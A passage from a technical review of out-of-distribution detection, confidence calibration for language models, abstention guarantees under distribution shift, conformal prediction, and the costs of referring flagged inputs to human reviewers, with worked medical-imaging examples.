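Calling this limit "irreducible" may be too strong, because it was estimated by training a simple linear classifier on familiar and unfamiliar images, using features from near the end of the network. A more flexible detector, or one that used earlier layers, might do better. The result still shows how hard the problem is, because the linear classifier had labelled examples of the unfamiliar images, which no real detector has.

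Instead of using a classifier, one can estimate how common each kind of input was in training and flag the rare ones, but this can fail. Li and colleagues show why with an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats $x = -2$ and $x = 2$ as equally rare. But $x = 2$ is about seven times as likely to come from the unfamiliar group as from the familiar one, while $x = -2$ is about 400 times as likely to come from the familiar group. If the unfamiliar group were centred on $-2$ instead, these figures would swap.

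The ideal score therefore depends on $p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})/p_0(x)$, whose numerator describes inputs that the developer has not seen. Li and colleagues urge researchers to find methods that directly estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution. But under premise 1, developers do not know what that distribution will be, so any such method has to assume something about it. Detectors work when the assumption is good, as ODIN's results on noise show. These experiments count against the idea that a classifier's confidence will reveal every kind of unfamiliar input without such an assumption.

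### Signals from language models

Researchers often can't tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a language model, so research on language models' confidence mostly tries to predict errors directly. The signal that takes the least computation is the probability of the words that the model generated. Multiplying these probabilities would penalise long answers, so researchers usually take their geometric mean. An answer made of three word fragments with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a product of 0.68 but a geometric mean of 0.88. With reasoning models, the probabilities from a long chain of intermediate steps can outweigh those of the few words that matter, so researchers may count only the final answer.

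Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence, even when they cannot see its word probabilities. But in the clinical comparison of 34 models described earlier, the more accurate models were no less confident on the questions they got wrong.

Agreement between samples is a less direct signal. A developer asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts how often the final answers match. For a question $x$ and an answer $a$, the quantity of interest is

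$$s(x,a) = \Pr(\text{a new answer matches } a \mid x)$$

Accurately estimating how often a model's answers to a question agree takes many samples, which is slow and expensive. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a method that learns to correct confidence scores from only two answers per question. Because two answers either match or don't, they are too few to estimate agreement on a single question, so the method averages over questions with similar scores. For example, if 1,000 questions have a word-probability score near 0.9 and the two answers match on 700 of them, the method replaces 0.9 with 0.7. It does this across the whole range of scores, and if one original score is higher than another, its corrected score can't be lower. After that, each new question needs only one answer.

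Zollo and colleagues tested the method on nine reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and general questions, in 36 combinations. Agreement tracked accuracy across the combinations, and the correction substantially reduced calibration error. The method needs no correct answers at any stage, which is an advantage in deployment, where engineers have few or none.

They also prove that the corrected score becomes calibrated as the number of questions grows, but calibrated to *agreement*. With $Z$ equal to one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, $S$ for agreement and $C$ for the corrected confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy satisfies

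$$\left|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\right| \leq \left|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\right| + \left|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\right|$$

More questions shrink the first term on the right, but slowly. Halving it takes 64 times as many questions, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The second term, which is the difference between being consistent and being right, does not shrink however many questions are used. If a model gives the same wrong drug dose nine times out of ten, agreement is high and the error goes undetected.

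The proof also assumes that the questions used for the correction come from the same distribution as those in deployment. A change of language or subject breaks this assumption. It may also widen the gap between agreement and accuracy, for example if a model consistently mistranslates a medical term in a language that was rare in its training data. Zollo and colleagues tested their method under such a mismatch between training and deployment and report that scores trained on agreement are more robust and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Since the method needs no labels, a developer could repeat the correction with questions from the new setting. This would realign the score with agreement there, but not necessarily with accuracy.

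The trained scores in that study belong to a family of methods that use a critic, a second model that evaluates the first one's answers. ConfidNet is an early example for images. Zollo and colleagues used a simple statistical model to predict, from the language model's internal state at the end of its answer, whether a second answer would match. When that state is not accessible, another language model can process the question and answer instead. In their tests, confidence taken from the version of a model that existed before its later training was poorly calibrated, although GPT-4 was better calibrated at that stage.

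Critics usually learn from answers marked right or wrong, and those answers have their own distribution. A critic trained on English arithmetic may be confidently wrong about Arabic geometry. The three-dataset design of Shafaei and colleagues would work well here. A developer could train the critic on English questions, set its threshold on French ones, and count how many wrong answers it catches on Arabic ones. The mathematics questions that Zollo and colleagues used already include all three languages.

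## What can be guaranteed when the test inputs may be anything

A critic that passes tests in French and Arabic may still fail on a kind of input that no test included. Experiments can't rule this out, because researchers can only test inputs they foresee. Theorists have therefore asked what an algorithm can guarantee whatever inputs it receives after deployment. An algorithm that is allowed to abstain can guarantee few silent errors, but only under strong assumptions, and it may have to abstain often.

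### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the program that looks for pneumonia using a single measurement, $x$, was trained only on scans that measured between −4 and 4, and that one deployed scan in ten measures about 10. There are two possible cases, one in which every scan near 10 shows pneumonia and one in which none does. The correct answers between −4 and 4 are the same in both cases, so the training data are the same, and so are the unlabelled scans that the hospital collects after installing the program.

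Any algorithm that works from these data must produce the same answers and confidence scores in both worlds. If it answers "pneumonia" for every scan near 10, it gets them all wrong in one world, and answering "no pneumonia" gets them all wrong in the other. It can avoid errors in both worlds only by abstaining on these scans, since tossing a coin still gets about half of them wrong in each.

The argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so a larger network or a better formula for the score makes no difference. More labelled scans help only if some of them lie near 10. The argument does allow a score that is low wherever the training data don't determine the answer. Such a score is safe in both worlds, although using it may mean discarding many correct answers.

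A useful guarantee has to limit needless abstentions as well as errors. A model that abstains on every input whose answer the training data do not determine can abstain on everything, even when the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, because a finite set of examples rarely determines the answer for any new input.

### Learning with abstention and a batch of unlabelled inputs

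*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantee for arbitrary test inputs that covers a broad range of classification problems. The guarantee holds even if an adversary inspects the trained classifier and then chooses the test inputs. The algorithm must be allowed to abstain, and it must see a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer.

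The method needs to see test inputs in a batch, as well as be able to abstain, because some errors are only detectable across many inputs. Even an excellent classifier gets some image wrong, and a spammer who finds that image can post it 10,000 times. If each copy looks ordinary, a method that examines one input at a time will accept them all, because only the number of near-identical images is suspicious. The same thing can happen without an attacker if a new disease produces many similar scans that each look normal.

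Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a rule whose correct answer is "yes" for numbers inside some unknown interval and "no" for all others. Suppose the training examples include "yes" at 3 and 5 and "no" at 1 and 7. Everything between 3 and 5 must be "yes", and everything below 1 or above 7 must be "no". The algorithm can abstain between 1 and 3 and between 5 and 7, and make no errors.

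If every training example is a "no", the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples, or beyond the outermost ones. Abstaining on every gap would mean abstaining on nearly every new input, so the algorithm counts the test inputs in each gap, abstains on any gap that contains more than $k$ of them, and answers "no" elsewhere. It can make at most $k$ errors, because the interval contains no training example and so fits inside a single gap. With 1,000 training examples, 1,000 test inputs and $k = 10$, at most 90 of the 1,001 gaps can contain more than ten test inputs, so the algorithm still answers over most of the gaps. It needs the test inputs to determine which gaps to avoid.

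Their general algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes of rules. It requires a training procedure that can find the rule in the class with the fewest errors on any set of labelled examples. Rejectron takes $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled test inputs, and works as follows.

1. It trains a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples in the usual way.
2. It searches the class for a rival rule $c$ that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the test inputs as possible.
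3. If they disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, it rejects every input on which they disagree and searches for another rival among those that remain.
4. When no rival disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$, it stops, and answers with $h$ wherever $h$ and all the rivals agree.

In the search, the algorithm maximises

$$s(c) = \text{err}_{\text{test}}(h,c) - (n+1)\,\text{err}_{\text{train}}(h,c)$$

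where $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test inputs that it has not yet rejected and on which $h$ and $c$ disagree, and $\text{err}_{\text{train}}$ is the share of training examples on which they disagree. A single disagreement on a training example lowers $s$ by more than 1, which is more than any number of disagreements on test inputs can add. The search can use ordinary training. The algorithm builds an artificial dataset that contains $n+1$ copies of each training example, with the answer $h$ gives, and one copy of each remaining test input, with the *opposite* of the answer $h$ gives. The rule that best fits this dataset is the rival.

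Rejectron makes few errors on the test inputs it accepts. The true rule agrees with $h$ on all the training examples, so it is a possible rival. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the accepted test inputs, the search would have found the true rule, or a rival that disagreed with $h$ even more, and would have continued. Rejectron also rarely abstains needlessly. Each rival agrees with $h$ on every training example, so Rejectron never rejects a training example and rarely rejects new inputs from the same distribution. Each round rejects more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, so the process ends within $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

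The formal guarantee depends on how flexible the class of rules is. Its VC dimension, $d$, is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals $d = 2$, because no interval can contain the outer two of three numbers and exclude the middle one. Suppose that someone draws $n$ familiar test inputs and an adversary replaces as many of them as it likes. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, Rejectron then answers wrongly on at most a share $\epsilon^*$ of the altered batch, and would reject at most a share $\epsilon^*$ of the original inputs, where

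$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For $d = 10$, $n = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, both shares are at most 5.9%. Halving this bound takes roughly four times as many examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no algorithm can improve on this square-root rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

The paper tested a simplified version of its method on handwritten letters. This version trained one classifier to recognise eight lower-case letters and another to distinguish the training images from the test batch, then rejected images that the second classifier clearly identified as coming from the test batch. Half of one test batch consisted of a few misread letters, each repeated 3,000 times with tiny changes, and half of another consisted of capitals. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors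 on either batch and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides when to abstain without seeing the test batch, had an error rate of 0.8% on the batch with capitals but 77% on the batch with repeated letters.

### What the guarantee assumes

The most important assumption is that the correct answer for each input is the same in training and deployment, so the only change is a covariate shift. The true rule must also belong to a class that the designer chose in advance, and the training labels must follow that rule without error. The algorithm needs to find the best rule in the class for any dataset, which is computationally hard even for some simple classes.

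Goldwasser and colleagues relax the requirement for perfect labels, but this weakens the guarantee. If the best rule in the class may be wrong on a share $\eta$ of cases in both training and deployment, no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate in deployment and the abstention rate on familiar inputs both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% when $\eta = 2\%$. This limit matters in medicine, where doctors may well disagree about 2% of scans.

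Collecting the batch also takes time. A hospital that needs an answer immediately can't wait for the next thousand scans, although it may still benefit from learning a week later that a group of them looked unusual. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an image filter this way once a day and sending the images it rejects for inspection. They also warn that most abstentions may fall on people who are under-represented in the training data, and they recommend collecting more varied data where possible rather than relying on abstention.

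### The price of a shift

Separate limits on errors and abstentions don't show whether a system is worth using. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) therefore combines errors and abstentions into one loss. The loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and $\alpha$ for an abstention, where the designer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

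Their algorithm considers every rule in the class that fits the training data. It then chooses where to abstain so that the average cost on the test batch would be as low as possible if the worst of those rules were the true one. The algorithm can compute this worst case because it depends only on the training examples, the unlabelled batch and the class of rules. The expected cost per input is at most

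$$\alpha \cdot \text{TV}(p_0, p^*) + \frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p^*$ are the training and deployment distributions, $d$ is the VC dimension, and $n$ is the number of training examples and also the number of test inputs. The total variation distance, TV, measures how little the two distributions overlap:

$$\text{TV}(p_0,p^*) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p_0(x) - p^*(x)|$$

The total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no input can come from both. If 10% of deployed scans come from a new kind of machine and could not have come from the training distribution, while the rest follow that distribution, the distance is 0.1.

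Suppose an abstention costs a twentieth as much as an error, so $\alpha = 0.05$, with $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$.

| Shift (TV) | Cost of the shift | Cost of limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0036 | 0.0086 |
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0036 | 0.0536 |

With TV at 0.1, the expected loss on 1,000 scans is at most equivalent to 8.6 errors, whereas a classifier that had to answer every time could get all 100 scans from the new machine wrong. The model stays safe by abstaining, and the loss from abstaining rises in proportion to the shift. With TV at 1, the bound is 53.6 errors. The guarantee still holds, but the model is no longer worth using, because a hospital that ignored it and sent every scan to a radiologist would have a loss equivalent to only 50 errors.

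The bound also depends heavily on the amount of data. With only 1,000 examples, the second term is 0.23, more than four times the cost of always abstaining. The bound also limits only the total cost, not abstentions and errors separately. A cost of 0.0086 could come from wrong answers on 0.86% of inputs, or from abstentions on 17% with no wrong answers.

More data can reduce the effect of some shifts, but not all. Suppose one kind of scan makes up 5% of the training data and 10% of deployed scans. TV is then 0.05, so the formula above includes at least 0.0025 for the shift, however large $n$ is. Kalai and Kanade prove a second bound for cases like this, in which no input is more than $k$ times as common in deployment as in training. It has no abstention term and multiplies the data term by $k$. Here $k = 2$, so with ten million examples the bound is about 0.0001. No such $k$ exists for scans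 from a machine that never appeared in training, and more examples from the old machines don't help with them.

Goldwasser and colleagues' limit on abstentions for familiar inputs also extends to deployed inputs. The algorithm rejects at most the share of familiar inputs it rejects plus the total variation distance (TV) between the familiar and deployed distributions. If TV is 1, the limit allows the algorithm to reject every deployed input.

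### Accepting or refusing a whole batch

An engineer may not need a decision about each scan. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that even a warning that a model performs badly on a new population would be valuable. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) studies algorithms that either accept a whole test distribution and supply a classifier for it, or refuse. If such an algorithm accepts, the classifier's error rate in deployment must be at most a chosen $\epsilon$ with high probability. If the test inputs come from the training distribution, the algorithm must accept with high probability.

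Their main method compares the moments of the two sets of inputs. The first moments are the averages of each measurement, the second moments include variances and correlations, and higher moments average products of more measurements. If any moment up to a chosen degree differs too much, the algorithm gives no answer. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer.

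The method works when one low-degree polynomial lies just above the true rule and another lies just below it. The squared gap between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so moments determine its average. If the training and test moments match, a gap that is small on average in the training data is also small on average in the test data, and a polynomial that fits the training data will also fit the test data. But the number of moments grows quickly with the degree. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and there are about 3.7 trillion ways to multiply four of them, each with its own moment.

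Klivans and colleagues prove that this approach works for decision trees, for rules that divide inputs with a flat boundary and for several related classes. For these results, they assume a particular kind of training distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction, but nothing about the test distribution. For some other classes, they prove that the running time must grow exponentially with the number of measurements, even though ordinary learning is considerably faster.

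This kind of test could frustrate users with its caution. The algorithm is only guaranteed to accept when the training and test distributions are identical, so it may refuse images from a new scanner that makes them all slightly paler, even if the change causes no errors. If it refuses because one ward supplies odd scans, it also refuses the scans from the rest of the hospital.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to neural networks that predict a number. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units and suitable training data, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of measurements and the required precision. For deeper networks with more general units, the bound on running time is much worse. It contains the factor

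$$2^{\tilde{O}\left(k\sqrt{k}\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer, $t$ is the depth and the notation $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. With 100 units, a depth of 3 and a permitted error of 0.1, the exponent is about 40,000 before those hidden factors. There may be faster algorithms, but nobody could run one that took this long.

### An assumption that unlabelled data cannot test

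All these guarantees assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed since training, and unlabelled data cannot show whether it has. In the two-worlds argument, suppose instead that the deployed scans all lie between −4 and 4, as in training, but that doctors in one world have redrawn the boundary of the diagnosis. The training data and the unlabelled scans are still the same in both worlds. Abstaining on unfamiliar scans does not help, because every scan is familiar, so the model would be safe only if it abstained on all of them.

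Klivans and colleagues measure this problem with a quantity $\lambda$, the smallest sum of training error rate and deployment error rate that any single rule in the class achieves. It is zero if one rule is right in both settings, and large if the correct answers have changed for many familiar inputs. They prove that no algorithm of their kind can guarantee an error rate below the order of $\lambda$. But $\lambda$ depends on the correct answers in deployment, which the algorithm never receives, so a hospital can get a certificate without being able to work out how much error it allows.

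I think the guarantees can still be useful. In some applications, the assumption holds for reasons outside the data. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of US law on illegal images. Whether an image is illegal depends only on the image itself, so the correct answer stays the same until the law changes. Also, when correct answers change, the inputs often change visibly too. Covid changed both what a fever meant and which patients were in hospital, so a test on the inputs might have raised an alarm, though it could not have identified the reason.

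Checking the model against labels from deployment is more reliable. If a radiologist reviews 300 randomly chosen scans and finds that the model got them all right, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. This requires no assumption about how the distributions differ, but it does require correct answers, which may arrive slowly or, as Goldwasser and colleagues note for private messages, may be off limits. The result applies only to the period the scans came from.

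### Whether a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

The methods so far use a batch of test inputs. ODIN and most other detectors must judge each image separately, after training only on familiar ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when any algorithm can learn to do this. They require the algorithm's performance to approach the best possible in its class as the number of familiar examples grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

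No algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, except in trivial cases. This is clearest when an input could come from either distribution. Whether a detector should accept it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and training on familiar examples gives no information about that.

Fang and colleagues then considered only pairs that don't overlap, so that in principle a perfect detector exists. Detection is still impossible to learn under conditions that many practical systems meet. For a standard type of network, it can be learned only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, and $256^{3072}$ possible pictures is far too many for finiteness to help in practice. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect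 a universal detector, and that engineers need to design different ones for different situations. They also prove that detection can be learned in some cases, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are somewhat more optimistic. Fang and colleagues look for a single number of examples that is enough for every distribution under consideration. Garov and Chaudhuri also study a weaker goal, in which the algorithm eventually finds a good detector but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution.

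Even this weaker goal cannot be guaranteed if we assume only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Suppose that familiar inputs can take any value between 0 and 1 except one, and that every unfamiliar input has exactly that missing value. A detector cannot learn the missing value from any finite number of familiar examples. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a share $q$ of inputs is unfamiliar, no detector can guarantee an expected error below $q(1-q)$ for all non-overlapping pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that accepts everything.

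Detection becomes possible if the designer knows that every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, a fixed number of examples is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for distributions whose density changes smoothly, and for some in which the familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes.

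These results help explain why detectors can work in practice despite the impossibility theorems, which concern the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have favourable properties such as a gap. But the designer has to know $\tau$ in advance, which requires knowing something about inputs nobody has seen. The number of examples needed to cover the familiar region also tends to grow exponentially with the number of measurements. This may partly explain why comparing images with their nearest training examples did badly on complex images in Shafaei and colleagues' tests.

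### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the true rule or the type of model, so developers can apply it to a language model without modifying the model. It returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions, and its developer has 999 questions with known answers that were not used in training. For each question, the developer subtracts the probability the model gave to the correct option from 1, so a higher number means the model thought the right answer less likely. The 900th smallest of these numbers becomes the threshold. For a new question, the method calculates the same number for each option and returns every option at or below the threshold. The system can answer if the method returns one option, and can pass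 the question on if it returns several.

The guarantee follows from how the numbers rank. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 999, the number for its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, and if it is, the set includes the correct option. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the questions would not change the probabilities. The 90% is an average over all questions, so coverage may be much lower on one subject and higher on another.

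A change in how the developer runs the model can break exchangeability, just as a shift in the inputs does. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only the temperature and the numerical precision of the model's parameters. Operators often change the precision to save memory. The study tested eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and aimed for prediction sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. In one deployment setting, with four-bit parameters and a temperature of 0.5, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time on average if the developer had chosen the threshold under the same setting. With thresholds from the eleven other settings, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

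The effect varied between models and datasets, and coverage was sometimes higher than the target. As a remedy, Doula and Mühlhäuser describe computing a threshold for each setting and using the largest. The guarantee then holds for every setting included, but the prediction sets may be larger and therefore less useful. A developer can list the settings because the developer controls them, but nobody can list all the inputs that users might supply.

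In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs to small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, as a program that routes customer messages might. The shifts included new subjects, changes in how often each option was correct, and lists without the right option. They wanted at most 10% of the system's answers to be wrong. When the system answered only if its conformal set contained one option, its error rate exceeded this limit in 9 to 14 of 27 tests, depending on the model. This is a harsh test because conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the right option, not that answers from single-option sets are usually right.

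A different method exceeded the limit in only 3 to 5 of the 27 tests. Saeed and colleagues trained a score to predict errors from several signs of uncertainty, using familiar data and two substitute shifts. They then tried increasingly permissive thresholds on separate labelled data, and stopped when they could no longer show with 90% confidence that the error rate was below 10%. They left an input's distance from the familiar data out of the score because distance was associated with errors under only some shifts. The 90% confidence applies only to data like those they used to choose the threshold. They write that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, and for those they report only how often the method failed.

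### How far this reaches large models

The guarantees for arbitrary test inputs are too weak to be useful for today's large language models, and Kalai and Kanade's bound is already uninformative for much smaller models. With a VC dimension of one million and one million labelled examples, its data term would be about 43, although the loss on an answer can't exceed 1. Bringing that term below 0.01 would take almost seven billion labelled examples. Large networks do much better on familiar data than bounds of this kind predict, so they may also do better when the inputs shift, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

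The other assumptions also fit open-ended tasks poorly. A request to summarise a contract has many acceptable answers, so there is no single true rule, and nobody can name in advance a small class of rules that contains one. Conformal prediction only partly avoids this problem. It handles a list of options well, and researchers have adapted it to free text, but its guarantee still holds only for data like those used to set the threshold.

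Theory therefore supports only a weaker form of premise 3. No score can distinguish right answers from wrong ones on every unforeseen input. A system can limit its silent errors by abstaining where its data do not determine the answer, but no theorem yet shows how large models can do this without abstaining far too often.

Developers can still use the procedures without the proofs. The operator of an assistant could train a classifier every night to distinguish the day's requests from those in its tests, and send the clearest differences to a reviewer, similar to what Goldwasser and colleagues did with letters. The operator could also send a request to several models that do equally well on the tests, and have the assistant abstain when they disagree, an idea similar to the one behind Rejectron. However, the models might all make the same mistake, and the nightly check comes too late if an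 agent has already sent a payment.

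## What happens after the model flags an input

Experiments on detectors such as ODIN end when the detector accepts or rejects an image, but in a hospital or a car, a flag averts harm only if someone or something acts on it in time. Premise 4 is that this can happen, and it concerns $a$ in the formula for harm averted, $n \times r \times a$.

### Abstention as a safe failure

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) treats abstention as a form of what engineers call "safe fail", in which a system stays safe when it fails to do its job. Electrical fuses, safety valves on boilers and dead man's switches on trains work this way. A blown fuse leaves the room dark but keeps the wiring from catching fire. Likewise, a classifier that abstains on a medical scan gives no diagnosis, which avoids giving the patient a wrong one, and a person typically then examines the scan.

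Varshney, drawing on engineering, defines safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected loss when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown but could in principle be learned. A hospital that knows its software misreads 2% of scans faces a risk. If it buys a new scanner and nobody has measured the software's error rate on the new images, the hospital also faces epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples, so it reduces the risk but not the epistemic uncertainty. A web portal's poor choice of news story falls outside the definition because its consequences are too minor to count as harm.

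He lists three other strategies. Inherently safe design removes the hazard, for example by building an airship that doesn't use hydrogen. Safety reserves leave a margin between the load engineers expect and the load that breaks the structure. Procedural safeguards include audits, training and posted warnings. Restricting the X-ray software to adult chests is closer to inherently safe design, and its advantage is that nobody has to react to a warning. Abstention does require a reaction, and it is safe only if what happens next is safer than the wrong answer would have been.

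Varshney also warns that the usual trigger for abstention, an input's closeness to the decision boundary, is unreliable where training examples are sparse. The boundary is where the favoured answer changes from one category to another. Classifiers are least confident near it, so engineers treat distance from it as confidence. This makes sense where there are many training examples, because the boundary lies where the two categories overlap. Where there are few, the boundary's position depends on the kind of function the engineers chose, and Varshney calls the distance "fairly meaningless". This is why the one-measurement pneumonia program described earlier was almost certain about a scan at 10. He recommends sending any input with a rare combination of features to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

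In *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, Gu and Easwaran (2019) describe a classifier that used two sensor readings to predict whether a wall-following robot was turning sharply to the right. Its training examples covered only a small part of the possible readings. It was right on almost 100% of those examples and 66% of the test examples, yet it remained very confident in regions where it had no training data.

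One method divides the possible readings into boxes, scores each box by how densely the training examples fill it, and rejects inputs from sparse boxes regardless of the classifier's confidence. Engineers can see which readings a sparse box covers and collect more data there. The method works much better for a few sensor readings than for photographs, for which nearly every box would be empty.

### The cost of answering and the cost of abstaining

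A fallback has its own costs. A radiologist's time is expensive, and a patient who waits for a second reading may get worse. Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_e$, an abstention costs $C_a$ and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $(1-p)\,C_e$ on average. The model should therefore answer only when

$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_a, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 1 - \frac{C_a}{C_e}$$

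Under Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, a model should answer only when the expected loss from an error is smaller than the loss from a review. If an error has a loss of 100 and a review has a loss of 5, the model should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a more general version, in which the cost of abstaining can vary by input. For example, referring a scan costs more at night, when the only radiologist is at home. If the cost rises from 5 to 20, the threshold for that scan falls from 95% to 80%.

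Under this rule, a confidence score only has to be on the correct side of the threshold, which is a weaker requirement than full calibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories in which the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the threshold is 80%. The model should answer whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, so the score doesn't need to distinguish between them.

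A distribution shift can cause a model to answer inputs it should send for review. Suppose an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, so the model should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. On familiar inputs, 97% of the answers it gives with 97% confidence are right, so answering costs 3 on average and is better than a review. After a shift, only 80% of the answers given with 97% confidence are right, so answering costs 20 on average, while a review would still cost 5. The model still reports 97% confidence, so none of these cases reaches a reviewer.

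*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which designers usually lack. It cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule did badly when the estimated probabilities were far off and proposed a separate threshold for each category. That could help if the model is overconfident about pneumonia but not about healthy lungs. However, somebody still has to set the thresholds, and those that suit the training distribution may not suit another hospital.

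The calculation should also include the reviewer's mistakes. If the radiologist misreads 10% of the scans the software refers, each abstention carries a penalty of 5 for the radiologist's time and 10 for the expected errors. The total of 15 lowers the confidence threshold for answering to 85%. A scan that is unfamiliar to the software may also be hard for the radiologist, so the fallback may be least reliable on the inputs it is meant to handle.

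### Counting the false alarms

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It accepts 95% of the familiar inputs and 4.3% of the unfamiliar ones, which was ODIN's result on cropped photographs. It flags about 96 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about one in six of its 591 flags is correct.

Although the detector is good, most of its flags are wrong because familiar inputs are much more common than unfamiliar ones. The proportion of wrong flags rises if unfamiliar inputs are rarer or harder to detect. The last row below uses ODIN's result on held-out categories from the same collection as its training images.

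| Unfamiliar inputs in 10,000 | Share of them accepted | Flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3% | 591 | 96 (16%) |
| 10 | 4.3% | 509 | 10 (2%) |
| 100 | 81.1% | 514 | 19 (4%) |

In these figures, a flag counts as right if the input is unfamiliar, even if the model's answer was correct. If the model gets half of the unfamiliar inputs wrong, only about one in twelve flags in the first row marks an error.

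Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the costs. Suppose again that an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, that reviewers are always right, and that the model makes no errors on familiar inputs. In the first row, the reviews cost about 2,950 and prevent 48 errors that would have cost about 4,800. In the second row, the reviews cost about 2,550 and prevent five errors that would have cost about 500, so the hospital would do better without the detector. The detector breaks even at about 58 unfamiliar inputs in 10,000. A hospital usually can't tell whether it is above or below that point, because it doesn't know how many unfamiliar inputs it receives.

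The calculation also assumes that reviewers treat the 500th flag as carefully as the first. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues doubt this in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They expect that organisations like those that run nuclear power plants and air traffic control may one day operate powerful models, and they see detectors as a crucial tool for warning the operators. A useful detector must catch most hazards and raise few false alarms, because too many false alarms cause people to stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. A radiologist who skims half of the flags may lose half of the benefit, even though the detector works as well as before.

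Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making each flag more informative. A detector could show where in the input the anomaly lies, or help operators separate harmless anomalies from dangerous ones. If it could reliably dismiss four out of five false alarms, the 591 flags in the first row would fall to about 195, and about half of those would be right. But telling harmless anomalies from dangerous ones means predicting whether the model's answer is wrong, which is the hard part of premise 3.

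### What people do with a confidence score

Many systems display the confidence score and leave the decision to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that human operators need to know when to trust a model and when to override it. Operators who can't tell may defer to the model too much and give up too much control. On this view, the score is useful only if it changes the operator's decision in the right cases.

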